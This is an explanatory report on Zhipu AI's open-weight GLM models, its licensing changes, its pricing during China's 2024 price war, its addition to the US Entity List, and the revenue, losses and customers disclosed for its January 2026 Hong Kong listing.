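# Zhipu AI's open GLM models, its paid business and its Hong Kong listing

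## Open models and paid services before 2025

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. Anyone can download many of its models for free. Its income comes from running, installing and supporting models for customers. The company uses the name Z.ai abroad. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology and changed its name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026. Zhipu is one of the few developers of free models that have to publish accounts, so its figures are direct evidence on whether releasing models openly can be profitable.

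Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded Zhipu AI in 2019. Caproasia lists Zhang Peng as chief executive and Liu Debing as chairman. The university incubated the company, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Zhipu and the university stayed close. Tang helped lead the research team behind the early models, and some of the team's main members worked at Zhipu as interns.

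*Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (Dong, 2024) reported that Zhipu had raised at least nine rounds of funding by June 2024, from Chinese state-backed funds, technology companies and venture capital firms. Its backers included Alibaba and Tencent, which also sell their own language models and so competed with Zhipu. Caproasia also lists Ant Group, Meituan, Xiaomi, the venture firm HongShan and Saudi Aramco's fund Prosperity7 as backers.

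### What Zhipu gives away and what it sells

A language model consists mostly of its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. When a developer publishes these "open weights", anyone with a powerful enough machine can run the model without contacting the developer. Zhipu and the press usually call this "open source", but the licence determines what a user may lawfully do. Licences range from permitting only research to permitting nearly everything. This makes a large difference to the developer's business, because a company that may not use the free weights commercially is still a possible customer.

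Zhipu sells its models in two ways. One is cloud-based deployment, in which the model runs on servers that Zhipu owns or rents. The customer's software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the customer usually pays by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. A thousand tokens come to about 750 English words or 500 Chinese characters. Zhipu AI's *大模型开放平台用户协议* (2024), the user agreement for what the company calls its open platform, covers API calls and related services over the internet. "Open" here means open to customers and doesn't refer to published weights.

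On-premise deployment puts the model on the customer's own machines. uSMART's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (02513)* describes this service as work customised to each customer's instructions. Open weights compete with it because a company with capable engineers can download a model and install it alone. Zhipu can therefore charge only when a customer wants a better model than the free one, changes to the free one, or someone to install it.

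### From GLM-130B to GLM-4-9B

GLM stands for General Language Model and was originally the name of a training method. GPT models learn by predicting each token from those before it, whereas GLM models learn by filling gaps in text. Training software replaces randomly chosen stretches of text with a single marker each, and the model must regenerate the missing words one token at a time, using the text on both sides of the gap. In one example from the code repository for *GLM-130B*, the first very large GLM model, a marker in a Chinese sentence replaces what an arch in Milan was built in 1807 to commemorate, and the model fills in "Napoleon's victory".

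In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) used short gaps in only 30% of the gap-filling sequences, because short gaps alone would not teach a model to write at length. In the other 70%, they removed the end of the passage, and the model had to continue from what remained.

GLM-130B had 130 billion parameters. The team trained it between 6 May and 3 July 2022 on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English, using 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. They chose the model's size so that one of these servers could run it, then compressed the weights so that four consumer graphics cards could run it too. Their stated goal was an open model at least as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept closed. GLM-130B scored 0.9% higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam then widely used by researchers.

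Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) announced GLM-130B on 4 August 2022 in *GLM-130B* (Tsinghua KEG, 2022), with a download link. The software around the model carried the permissive Apache-2.0 licence, but the weights had their own licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *GLM-130B License* reproduces in full. It allowed use "solely for your non-commercial research purposes", barred commercial and military use, and was revocable. Zhipu's largest model was therefore open in 2022, but no company could lawfully build a product on it. In the slides *ChatGLM*, Tang (2023) counted requests for research use from about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries by March 2023, including Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba.

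The split between free and paid models dates from 14 March 2023, when the team put a chat version of the large model, ChatGLM-130B, on its website and published the weights of a much smaller one, ChatGLM-6B, with 6.2 billion parameters. Tang described the large model as "not open-sourced, but available through API". The small one could run, when compressed, on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) recalled in *ChatGLM*, their history of the model family, that the small model drew far more attention than the team had expected.

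At first, ChatGLM-6B's licence was no more open to commercial use than its predecessor's. The Tsinghua group's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists three versions of the licence, dated 13 March, 24 May and 8 July 2023 (THUDM, 2023). The May version of ChatGLM-6B Model Team's *The ChatGLM-6B License* still limited users to non-commercial research. The July version removed that limit but kept the ban on military use. It expressly excluded ChatGLM2-6B, the successor released on 25 June, so for six days companies could use the old model but not the new one. On 14 July, a revision of ChatGLM2-6B Model Team's *The ChatGLM2-6B License* allowed commercial use of the new model too. Zhipu and the Tsinghua group announced free commercial use of both models the same day. Longport's *Big Model "Android Moment"* presented this as a follow-up to Meta's announcement of a commercial version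 of its LLaMA model.

According to the model descriptions from THUDM and in *ChatGLM2-6B*, companies had to fill in a questionnaire before using the models commercially for free. Neither licence text contained this condition. The form was on the website of Zhipu's paid API platform. Registration was free, but it let Zhipu learn which companies were using its free models commercially and brought them to the site where it sold its larger ones. Zhipu did not disclose at the time how many of these users went on to buy anything.

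A third small model, ChatGLM3-6B, followed in October 2023. Zhipu released its new flagship, GLM-4, on 16 January 2024, this time without downloadable weights. Developers could use it through the API, and a version that could browse the web, run code and draw pictures was available on Zhipu's website and in its mobile apps. Zeng and colleagues describe GLM-4's training data and design but give no parameter count.

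The open counterpart, GLM-4-9B, came out on 5 June 2024. It had about 9 billion parameters and was trained on roughly ten trillion tokens, about ten times as many as ChatGLM-6B. Its later-stage training used the same data and procedure as the May version of GLM-4. It scored 74.7 on MMLU, compared with 83.3 for the paid model. ChatGLM-6B, released fifteen months earlier, had scored 25.2, about what guessing would score on four-option questions.

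*The glm-4-9b License* put the registration requirement into the legal text. Academic researchers could use the model freely, and companies could use it at no charge once they had registered. Unlike the July 2023 texts, the licence also required anyone who offered a product based on the model to display the words "Built with glm-4". Any model that a developer trained or improved with it had to have a name beginning with "glm-4". Military use remained forbidden. Zhipu kept such conditions until 2025, when it moved to the MIT License, a short permissive text that requires neither registration nor payment.

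From March 2023 to the end of 2024, Zhipu generally opened its smaller models and offered its best model only through its API. In 2022, by contrast, it had published the weights of its largest model under a research-only licence. Size alone did not determine which models it opened. By mid-2024 the API also offered GLM-4-Air, a cheaper model that performed about as well as the January version of GLM-4, but the team's list of its open releases does not include it.

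Zeng and colleagues report that the open models together were downloaded more than 10 million times from Hugging Face in 2023. Tang's slides give the same figure for ChatGLM-6B alone, along with more than 600 open-source applications that developers had built on it. ChatGLM2-6B was still downloaded 429,014 times a month in 2026, three years after its release. These numbers are evidence of wide circulation but a poor count of users, since one automated system can fetch the same files many times. Zhipu earned no licence fees from the downloads.

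### Paid services and the 2024 price cuts

Zhipu began preparing to sell access before its first large model existed. It opened its commercial platform in 2021, according to etnet's company profile. By late 2023 the platform offered three chat models. Tang's slides list their prices as 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002 per 1,000 tokens, evidently in yuan, or RMB 10, 5 and 2 per million. The most expensive model was for work that needed knowledge and reasoning, and the cheapest was for customer service and sorting text. The company launched Zhipu Qingyan, a chat assistant for the general public, in August 2023. Businesses bought both cloud and on-premise services, mainly within China. Zawya's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS TECHNOLOGY JSC LTD* lists their fields as including finance, manufacturing, retail and healthcare.

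The price of API access in China collapsed in May 2024. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* attributes the collapse to DeepSeek V2, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released on 6 May at RMB 1 to 2 per million tokens. Baidu was then charging RMB 120 per million for its best model. Zhipu was among the first to respond, five days later and before the large technology companies. The table gives prices from KrASIA for May, from Dong for GLM-4, and from a trade-news post, *Disruptive Pricing*, for the two smaller models that Zhipu introduced in June.

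| Developer and model | Date in 2024 | Old price (RMB per million tokens) | New price (RMB per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 | 6 May | new model | 1 to 2 |
| Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 11 May | 5 | 1 |
| ByteDance Doubao | 15 May | new price list | 0.8 |
| Alibaba Qwen-Long | 21 May | 20 | 0.5 |
| Zhipu GLM-4 | 5 June | – | 100 |
| Zhipu GLM-4-Air | June | new model | 1 |
| Zhipu GLM-4-Flash | June | new model | 0.1 |

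Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance advertised its price as 99% below the industry average for business users. Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* reported that Baidu made two of its smaller models free within hours of Alibaba's cut, and that Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek soon did the same with their lightest models. Zhipu cut prices a second time on 5 June, the day it published GLM-4-9B. According to Dong, it cut the price of what it called its most popular model by more than half. GLM-4 still cost a thousand times as much per token as GLM-4-Flash, so the price war had lowered prices much more at the cheap end of Zhipu's range than at the top. At the cheap end, customers could also download a small open model and pay Zhipu nothing.

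Lee Kai-Fu, chief executive of the start-up 01.AI, did not join the price cuts and kept his company's newest model at RMB 20. KrASIA explained that the large companies could afford to go lower because they used models to promote their cloud-computing services, where they expected to earn the money back. It judged the outlook for start-ups to be worse. Zhang Peng, however, attributed the cuts to better technology, denied that they were "a simple price war" and said that Zhipu could take part without losing money. Outsiders could not check this last claim in 2024, because Zhipu's revenue and margins for 2022 to 2024 became public only with the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing.

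At the same event, Zhipu claimed 300,000 enterprise-level customers and usage of more than 40 billion tokens a day across all its models. At RMB 1 per million tokens, 40 billion tokens would bring in RMB 40,000 a day, less than $6,000. At the GLM-4 price, they would bring in RMB 4 million. Actual revenue depended on the mix of models, which the company did not disclose, and on how much of the traffic came from its own consumer app. A business that relied on the cheaper models would have needed far more traffic to cover the cost of developing new ones.

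On-premise projects did not depend on token prices in the same way. In August 2024, the research firm Gartner reported that Chinese API costs had fallen by more than 90% for several developers. In Gartner's report on the price war, *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024) nonetheless expected very little short-term effect on businesses, because they had few deployment options and were still at an early stage of adoption. They predicted that companies would move their AI work from their own machines to the cloud over time.

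## 2025, from the US Entity List to an open flagship model

On 16 January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide the foreign organisations on this list with items covered by US export rules. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) explains the decision in one sentence, stating that the ten companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It doesn't describe any military project or customer.

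To add an organisation to the Entity List, the Commerce Department needs "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved, or may become involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. TechCentral described Zhipu's addition to the list as a last-minute measure of the outgoing Biden administration. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the department was showing that support for China's military modernisation had consequences.

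Zhipu rejected the decision on its WeChat account, as Cash (2025) reported in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. In the full statement, which appears in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, the company said that the decision lacked any factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had all the core technology for large models itself. Zhipu was referring to its software and research, and didn't mention chips, the American products a model developer is most likely to need.

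### What the listing restricts

Anyone supplying Zhipu with an item covered by the US Export Administration Regulations now needs a licence. The department reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse them. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China, so a Chinese distributor would need a US licence to sell Zhipu American chips it already holds. Goods already on their way on 16 January could arrive without a licence until 18 February.

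Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu had also received a stricter designation, Footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. But the rule's entry for the parent company does not include that footnote. Other US rules restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, whether or not the buyer is on the list.

The Entity List designation limits what others may supply to Zhipu, but it does not in itself bar anyone from downloading its models, using its API or paying it to install a model. Zhipu earned RMB 17.9 million from on-premise customers in Malaysia and Singapore in the first half of 2025, up from RMB 1.1 million in all of 2024. Another RMB 0.9 million came from other countries, including the United States.

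Zhipu also secured three rounds of government-backed funding within a single month, Mo and Goh (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race*. The latest was RMB 300 million ($41.5 million) from the city of Chengdu, about as much as Zhipu's revenue for all of 2024, which Liu and Osawa put at $42 million in *Chinese AI Developer Zhipu's First Half Revenue Grew Fourfold*.

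### Whether Zhipu needed American chips

Before its Hong Kong listing, Zhipu told prospective investors that between 2022 and June 2025 it had not relied on any item covered by the US export rules. It concluded that the Entity List had not materially harmed its business. Its directors expected no material harm in the near future, provided that the United States did not widen the rules or list more companies.

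The claim is surprising given the hardware behind Zhipu's models. The team trained GLM-130B on Nvidia A100 chips in mid-2022, within the period the statement covers. The United States restricted A100 sales to China later that year. In July 2025, Zhang Peng said that GLM-4.5, the company's new flagship, needed eight Nvidia H20 chips to run, though he did not necessarily mean that Zhipu itself ran it on H20s. The H20 is a scaled-down H100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai releases cost-efficient GLM-4.5 reasoning model* (2025). Nvidia designed it for China to comply with US restrictions, and eWeek's *China's New AI Model GLM-4.5 Undercuts DeepSeek on Price and Efficiency* noted that new shipments still depended on US licences. Zhang also said that Zhipu had enough computing power and did not need to buy more chips.

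Renting computing power may explain the difference. Zhipu paid outside providers RMB 35.8 million for computing to serve its customers in the first half of 2025, and it also bought computing services for research. A company that rents time on a server doesn't take delivery of the chips inside it, so Zhipu's statement could be legally correct even if the company depended on American chips in practice.

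Zhipu has also worked on running its models on chips from two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. This would make it less dependent on Nvidia, but it is only weak evidence that Zhipu could have developed its largest models without American hardware, because moving a finished model to a different chip is usually easier than training a new one there. The company's continued growth supports its claim that being added to the Entity List had caused no serious harm by mid-2025. Zhipu's future supply of computing is less certain, because the companies that rent out computing also need chips.

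### The MIT License and GLM-4.5

In April 2025, three months after the US added it to the Entity List, Zhipu published a group of new models under the MIT License. The largest had 32 billion parameters. They included GLM-Z1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a "rumination" version that can also look up information as it works. The new licence did not require the registration or the "Built with glm-4" label that Zhipu had required for GLM-4-9B. Unlike Zhipu's earlier licences, it also did not ban military use.

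Zhipu still kept some models closed. In March it had launched a free research assistant, AutoGLM Rumination. A competing assistant, Manus, cost up to $199 a month. AutoGLM Rumination ran on two models that Mo and Goh described as proprietary. Zhipu claimed that one of them, GLM-Z1-Air, matched DeepSeek's R1 while running up to eight times faster.

On 28 July 2025, Zhipu went further than it had with its April release by publishing the weights of its best model, GLM-4.5. It began selling access to the model the same day. Companies could use GLM-4.5 commercially without asking or paying Zhipu, which the licence for GLM-130B had not allowed.

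The model has 355 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 32 billion for any one token. Most layers split part of their calculation among 160 small networks, called experts. For each token, another small network, the router, scores the experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One further expert processes every token. The layer combines their results and passes them to the next layer, which has its own router. Training determines what each expert does, so an expert may not specialise in a subject that a person would recognise.

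GLM-4.5 uses about 9% of its parameters at each step, which saves a great deal of computation. According to *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), Zhipu and Tsinghua chose fewer experts and more layers than DeepSeek did, after finding that deeper models reasoned better. They also released GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model of the same kind with 106 billion parameters.

The team trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as it used for GLM-130B. About 15 trillion were general text, and the other 8 trillion were mainly about programming, reasoning and tool use. The team then trained separate versions for reasoning, tool use and general conversation, and trained a single model on the answers those versions produced. Users can set that model to reason before answering or to reply immediately.

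The team compared GLM-4.5 with other leading models on twelve tests, using the versions available on 28 July 2025. It came third on average, and second on tasks that require a model to act through tools, behind OpenAI's o3. Some of the individual results were:

- 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software. This was higher than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to Claude Sonnet 4.
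- 91.0% on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students.
- 26.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web that is hard to locate. Claude Opus 4 scored 18.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini-high 28.3%.

Zhipu and Tsinghua chose the tests and ran this comparison themselves, but they published the software they used so that others could repeat it. The free model scored close to the best paid models of that summer. A year earlier, GLM-4-9B had been clearly weaker than Zhipu's own paid model.

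### Why users pay for a free model

Mixture of experts reduces computation much more than it reduces memory. The experts in use change from token to token, so the whole model has to be in memory. At the common two bytes per parameter, GLM-4.5's 355 billion parameters take up 710 gigabytes. The 32 billion used for each token would take up only 64 gigabytes.

A standard H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 768. GLM-4.5 fits, with 58 gigabytes left for the conversations it is processing. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the model's size and leaves much more room, but sometimes slightly reduces quality. The table does the same calculation for other open models, using the parameter counts in *GLM-4.5*.

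| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Memory at two bytes each (GB) | Memory at one byte each (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 12 | 212 | 106 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 | 32 | 710 | 355 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 1,342 | 671 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,043 | 32 | 2,086 | 1,043 |

Zhang said that DeepSeek's model needed sixteen H20 chips, twice as many as GLM-4.5, according to Digital Watch's *Z.ai unveils cheaper, advanced AI model GLM-4.5*. This agrees with the two-byte column, where 1,342 gigabytes require fourteen chips, or in practice two servers of eight. However, DeepSeek published its weights mainly in a one-byte format, which takes up 671 gigabytes and would fit on eight H20s. The difference Zhang described therefore depends partly on how each model is stored.

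Few small companies have a server of this kind, and many have little reason to get one. Liu and Hu, in *智谱GLM-4.5,这款国产旗舰大模型开源成全球焦点*, gave Zhipu's lowest API prices at launch as RMB 0.8 per million tokens sent to the model and RMB 2 per million tokens it writes. At those prices, a company that sends 10 million tokens a day and receives 2 million back, about nine million English words in total, would pay RMB 12 a day, or roughly RMB 4,400 a year. Eight data-centre chips cost far more than that, and their owner pays for them even when nobody uses the model. Running the model privately makes more sense for a company with very heavy use, or one that can't send its data to an outside provider.

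The same low prices limited what Zhipu could earn. It had charged RMB 100 per million tokens for GLM-4 in June 2024, and by July 2025 the lowest rates for its flagship were at least 98% lower. PYMNTS's *Z.ai Says New AI Model Costs Less to Use Than DeepSeek* gave the dollar prices as 11 cents for input and 28 cents for output, against 14 cents and $2.19 for DeepSeek's R1. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that GLM-4.5 was also free to use in the Zhipu Qingyan app and on the Z.ai website.

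### Competition from other hosts

Customers who don't want to run GLM-4.5 themselves don't have to buy access from Zhipu. The MIT License lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. A cloud company can therefore put GLM-4.5 on its own servers and sell access at any price, without paying Zhipu a fee or telling it how many customers it has. Unlike the licence for GLM-130B, the MIT License has no clause that would let Zhipu withdraw this permission later.

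After the launch, Zhipu ranked consistently among the ten most used model developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models through one API. This use doesn't always earn Zhipu money, because OpenRouter can send requests for an open model to other companies that host it. Those companies didn't pay to train the model. If one of them also runs it more cheaply, Zhipu has to match its price, offer a better service or lose the customer. This competition keeps the price of access close to the cost of computing and leaves Zhipu little money to develop the next model.

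In addition to selling individual tokens, Zhipu offered the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for using GLM models in programming tools. It launched the plan shortly before 30 September 2025 to earn more directly from individual users, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025). On 30 September it also released GLM-4.6, an update with stronger programming abilities. A subscription brings in regular income and gives customers a reason to stay, but the provider bears the cost when subscribers use the model heavily. Other hosts could offer similar plans with the same open models.

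### Zhang Peng's explanations

On the day GLM-4.5 was released, Zhang explained why Zhipu had opened the model in the interview with Liu and Hu for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. He called open source a major strategic direction for academic research and the country. He said that a company had particular considerations each time it chose when to open a model, and that this release could encourage researchers and businesses to rethink how AI was developing. He described OpenAI as completely closed and said that Zhipu, by contrast, used openness to advance science and bring companies, universities and research institutes together. Shenzhen Government Online reported a similar remark, that the company was "accelerating AI for everyone" by opening its work.

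None of these reasons explains how giving away the best model would make money. Nor did Zhang name DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 as a reason for the change. He presented GLM-4.5 as a continuation of what Zhipu had done with GLM-130B in 2022 and its small chat model in 2023. That history is accurate, but it leaves out the period in between, when Zhipu kept its best models closed. By July 2025 it was competing with several strong open models, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's latest Qwen releases, so customers had less reason to pay for a closed GLM model of similar quality. Competition was therefore probably part of the reason for the change, though Zhang didn't say so.

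In TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025), Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, welcomed DeepSeek's rise because it had increased interest in AI and led to wider use. Zhang Peng told Liu and Osawa that Zhipu's revenue had grown as much as fourfold in the first half of the year. Liu and Osawa attributed this partly to DeepSeek's R1, which had prompted city governments and businesses across China to try using AI. This is evidence that a free model can create demand for paid services, including those of a competitor. The revenue figure doesn't measure the effect of GLM-4.5, which came out four weeks after the half-year ended.

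At the launch of GLM-4.6 in September, Zhang said that overseas revenue was beginning to grow and that Zhipu was competing with OpenAI and others for business customers. OpenAI had portrayed Zhipu in June as part of Beijing's effort to spread Chinese AI abroad, but Zhang described the expansion as "normal business". According to Free Malaysia Today, he did not yet plan to compete directly with American companies for consumer subscriptions. Chinese consumers had been reluctant to pay for AI, but he thought this could change within a few years as prices fell and people came to value it more. Until then, Zhipu would have to earn most of its money from businesses and developers, who were also the customers most able to run its free models themselves or pay another host to run them.

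## The prospectus and the Hong Kong listing

Zhipu spent far more on developing models than it earned from customers, so it depended on investors. Bamboo Works counted at least RMB 2 billion of new funding in the first months of 2025, including an RMB 1 billion round that Hangzhou's city government led. State funds from Shanghai invested another $140 million that summer, Caixin Global (2025) reported. But Zhipu used up an average of RMB 327.3 million a month in the first half of the year, so RMB 2 billion would last only about six months. A stock market listing gave it access to more money.

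### From a mainland filing to Hong Kong

Zhipu made a preliminary filing for a listing in mainland China in April 2025. It later chose Hong Kong to attract more overseas investors, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. But in a notice under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, the company excluded US persons from the offer, citing a US rule on foreign investment that took effect in January 2025. Juro Osawa wrote in The Information that US restrictions had also limited the private capital available to Zhipu and its Shanghai competitor MiniMax.

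Zhipu met none of the Hong Kong exchange's three ordinary listing tests, which require either past profits or a high market value combined with substantial revenue. It used Chapter 18C of the listing rules, a separate route for specialist technology companies that spend heavily on research and may still be making losses. Zhipu qualified because it worked in AI, already had commercial sales and expected a market value above HK$6 billion. Under this route, it had to warn investors that shares in such companies are hard to value and carry high risks.

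Zhipu passed the exchange's hearing and published a draft prospectus on 19 December 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025). The draft contained the accounts but not the price or size of the offer, which appeared in the final prospectus on 30 December. Investors had until 5 January to apply, and trading began on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax listed. Linklaters (2026), Zhipu's law firm, called the listing the world's first public offering by a developer of large AI models.

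### The share offer

Zhipu sold 37,419,500 new shares, or 8.5% of the company, at HK$116.20 each. This raised about HK$4.35 billion, or HK$4.17 billion after costs. Baker McKenzie (2026), the underwriters' law firm, put the company's value at about HK$51 billion ($6.55 billion), which was roughly 150 times its 2024 revenue. On 4 February the underwriters used an option to take another 5,612,900 shares at the same price, which brought Zhipu a further HK$632.6 million after costs.

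Eleven "cornerstone" investors, who committed to buy shares before the offer opened, put in more than HK$2.98 billion, nearly 70% of the total, according to Conventus Law. They included Taikang Life Insurance and the fund manager GF Fund. The Hong Kong public applied for more than 1,159 times as many shares as it was offered, but Zhipu had initially set aside only 5% of the offer for the public. Demand for the much larger international part was about 15 times the supply.

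Zhipu planned to spend HK$2.92 billion, 70% of the net proceeds, on developing its models. It allotted 10% each to the platform where it sells them, to partnerships and investments in other companies, and to running costs. Caixin Global reported that the research money was for 2026 to 2028. That sum, about RMB 2.6 billion, would have covered only ten months of research at Zhipu's early 2025 rate of spending.

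The shares opened at HK$120 on the first day and briefly fell below the offer price. The bank responsible for supporting the price bought 722,600 shares at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20. The shares then recovered to close at HK$131.50, up 13.2%, according to Cha, in *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*. Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, reported the same close and a market value of HK$57.89 billion. Lv (2026), in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, reported a close of HK$130.60 and quoted a letter to employees in which Tang Jie said the listing reflected the market's recognition of Zhipu's "technological and commercial value".

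### Revenue and losses

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in both 2023 and 2024, but its losses grew faster. Amounts in the table are in millions of RMB.

| Period | Revenue | Research spending | Loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 143.7 | 97.4 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 788.0 | 621.0 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 2,958.0 | 2,465.6 |
| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | 1,594.7 | 2,357.9 | 1,752.0 |

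The adjusted loss is Zhipu's own measure. It leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the carrying amount of investors' instruments. The last item comes from earlier investors' rights to sell their shares back to Zhipu, which count as a debt under accounting rules. Whenever the value of that debt rose, Zhipu recorded an expense, although it paid no cash.

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu's reported loss exceeded its adjusted loss by RMB 605.9 million. The investors' rights accounted for RMB 429.3 million, share-based pay for RMB 158.9 million and listing costs for RMB 17.7 million. The rights ended when Zhipu listed, so the largest of these expenses would not continue. The adjusted loss is therefore the better guide to the business's losses, though it makes them look slightly too small because it leaves out share-based pay, which uses no cash but reduces the other shareholders'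 portion of the company.

Even the adjusted loss rose from 1.7 times revenue in 2022 to 7.9 times in 2024. It was 9.2 times revenue in the first half of 2025, but a half-year is hard to compare with a full year because Zhipu earned most of its 2024 revenue after June. From the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, revenue grew by 325% and the adjusted loss by 70%. Revenue growth then slowed to just over 60% year on year in the third quarter of 2025, by Zhipu's estimate.

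Research was by far Zhipu's largest expense. Zhou reports in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* that more than 70% of research spending in the first half of 2025 went on computing services. That is at least RMB 1.1 billion, about thirty times what Zhipu paid for the computing that served its customers.

Zhipu would have lost about RMB 300 million from operations in the first half of 2025 even if it had spent nothing on research. It made a gross profit of RMB 95.4 million, but spent RMB 208.6 million on sales and marketing and RMB 185.2 million on administration.

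### On-premise and cloud sales

On-premise deployment brought in 84.8% of revenue and all of the gross profit in the first half of 2025. Gross profit is the revenue left after direct costs, such as computing and the wages of staff who install models, and gross margin is that profit as a share of revenue.

| Period | On-premise revenue (RMB million) | On-premise gross margin | Cloud revenue (RMB million) | Cloud gross margin |
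|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 54.8 | 53.6% | 2.6 | 76.1% |
| 2023 | 112.6 | 68.2% | 11.9 | 31.0% |
| 2024 | 263.9 | 66.0% | 48.5 | 3.4% |
| First half of 2025 | 161.8 | 59.1% | 29.1 | −0.4% |

On-premise revenue was six times as high in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier and accounted for more than 90% of Zhipu's growth. This business is profitable before research and overheads but hard to expand quickly, because each project needs staff to adapt and install the model. Zhipu records the revenue only when the customer accepts the finished work, so income can vary greatly from one half-year to the next.

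The cloud business's revenue grew by 61% over the same period, but its direct costs rose by 126% and slightly exceeded revenue. Its 76.1% margin in 2022 means little, because sales that year were only RMB 2.6 million and Zhipu recorded no payments to outside computing providers in its direct costs. The fall from 31.0% in 2023 to 3.4% in 2024 is more informative, and coincided with the 2024 price war.

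Zhipu's margin had disappeared before the company released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, so giving away its best model cannot have caused the fall. Competition from other developers' open models may have contributed. These accounts do not show whether GLM-4.5 later helped or harmed cloud sales.

Zhipu reported average usage of 4.2 trillion tokens a day in November 2025, about a hundred times the volume it had claimed in June 2024. But at a margin of zero, more usage brings in more revenue without helping to pay for research. Zhipu needed either higher prices or lower computing costs per token.

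### Companies and governments as customers

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which Zhipu hired for the prospectus, ranked it second among Chinese language-model providers by 2024 revenue. Zhipu had 6.6% of the market, behind the partly state-owned iFlytek with 9.4% and ahead of Alibaba with 6.4%. These percentages are consistent with shares of the RMB 4.7 billion that institutions spent on language models that year, excluding the RMB 0.6 billion spent by individuals. Institutions spent RMB 3.8 billion of their total on on-premise deployment, so Zhipu's reliance on such projects was normal for the Chinese market then.

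Zhipu said its models had served more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025 and more than 12,000 by September. A year earlier it had claimed 300,000 "enterprise-level" customers, which probably included companies that had only registered on its platform.

Zhipu's five largest customers accounted for 61.5% of revenue in 2023, 45.5% in 2024 and 40.0% in the first half of 2025. In that last period they paid an average of about RMB 15 million each. All the other customers together paid RMB 114.5 million, an average of at most about RMB 14,000 per institution. Although Zhipu was becoming less dependent on its largest customers, losing one or two of them would still have cut its revenue substantially.

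Several of the companies it named used its models for fairly ordinary tasks:

- Kingsoft Office, which makes office software, used them to summarise and write documents.
- The recruitment site Zhaopin.com built a chat assistant for jobseekers and employers.
- The dairy company Mengniu offered an "AI nutritionist" that answers questions about healthy eating.

State organisations were also important customers. ChinaTalk reported that telecoms companies, which are mostly state-owned in China, provided 13.6% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue in 2025, and that other public-sector customers provided a further 29.4%. It said these percentages covered the first nine months of the year, but the overseas revenue it gave for the same period matches Zhipu's accounts for the first six, so the percentages probably cover six months too. If so, telecoms and the public sector together paid about RMB 70 million,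 or 36% of Zhipu's total revenue.

Zhipu did not name its largest customers, but ChinaTalk concluded from a description in the prospectus that the second largest in 2025 was "almost certainly" the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. Zhipu's work for cities included models that monitor bus traffic and estimate arrival times. It was also helping to build national and municipal model platforms in Southeast Asia.

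Public bodies often prefer on-premise deployment because it keeps their data on their own machines. They could have installed an open model themselves, so their payments are the clearest evidence in the accounts that customers will pay a developer that releases some of its models for free. The payments are weaker evidence that open release works as a strategy, because Zhipu did not separate projects that used its free models from those that used its closed ones.

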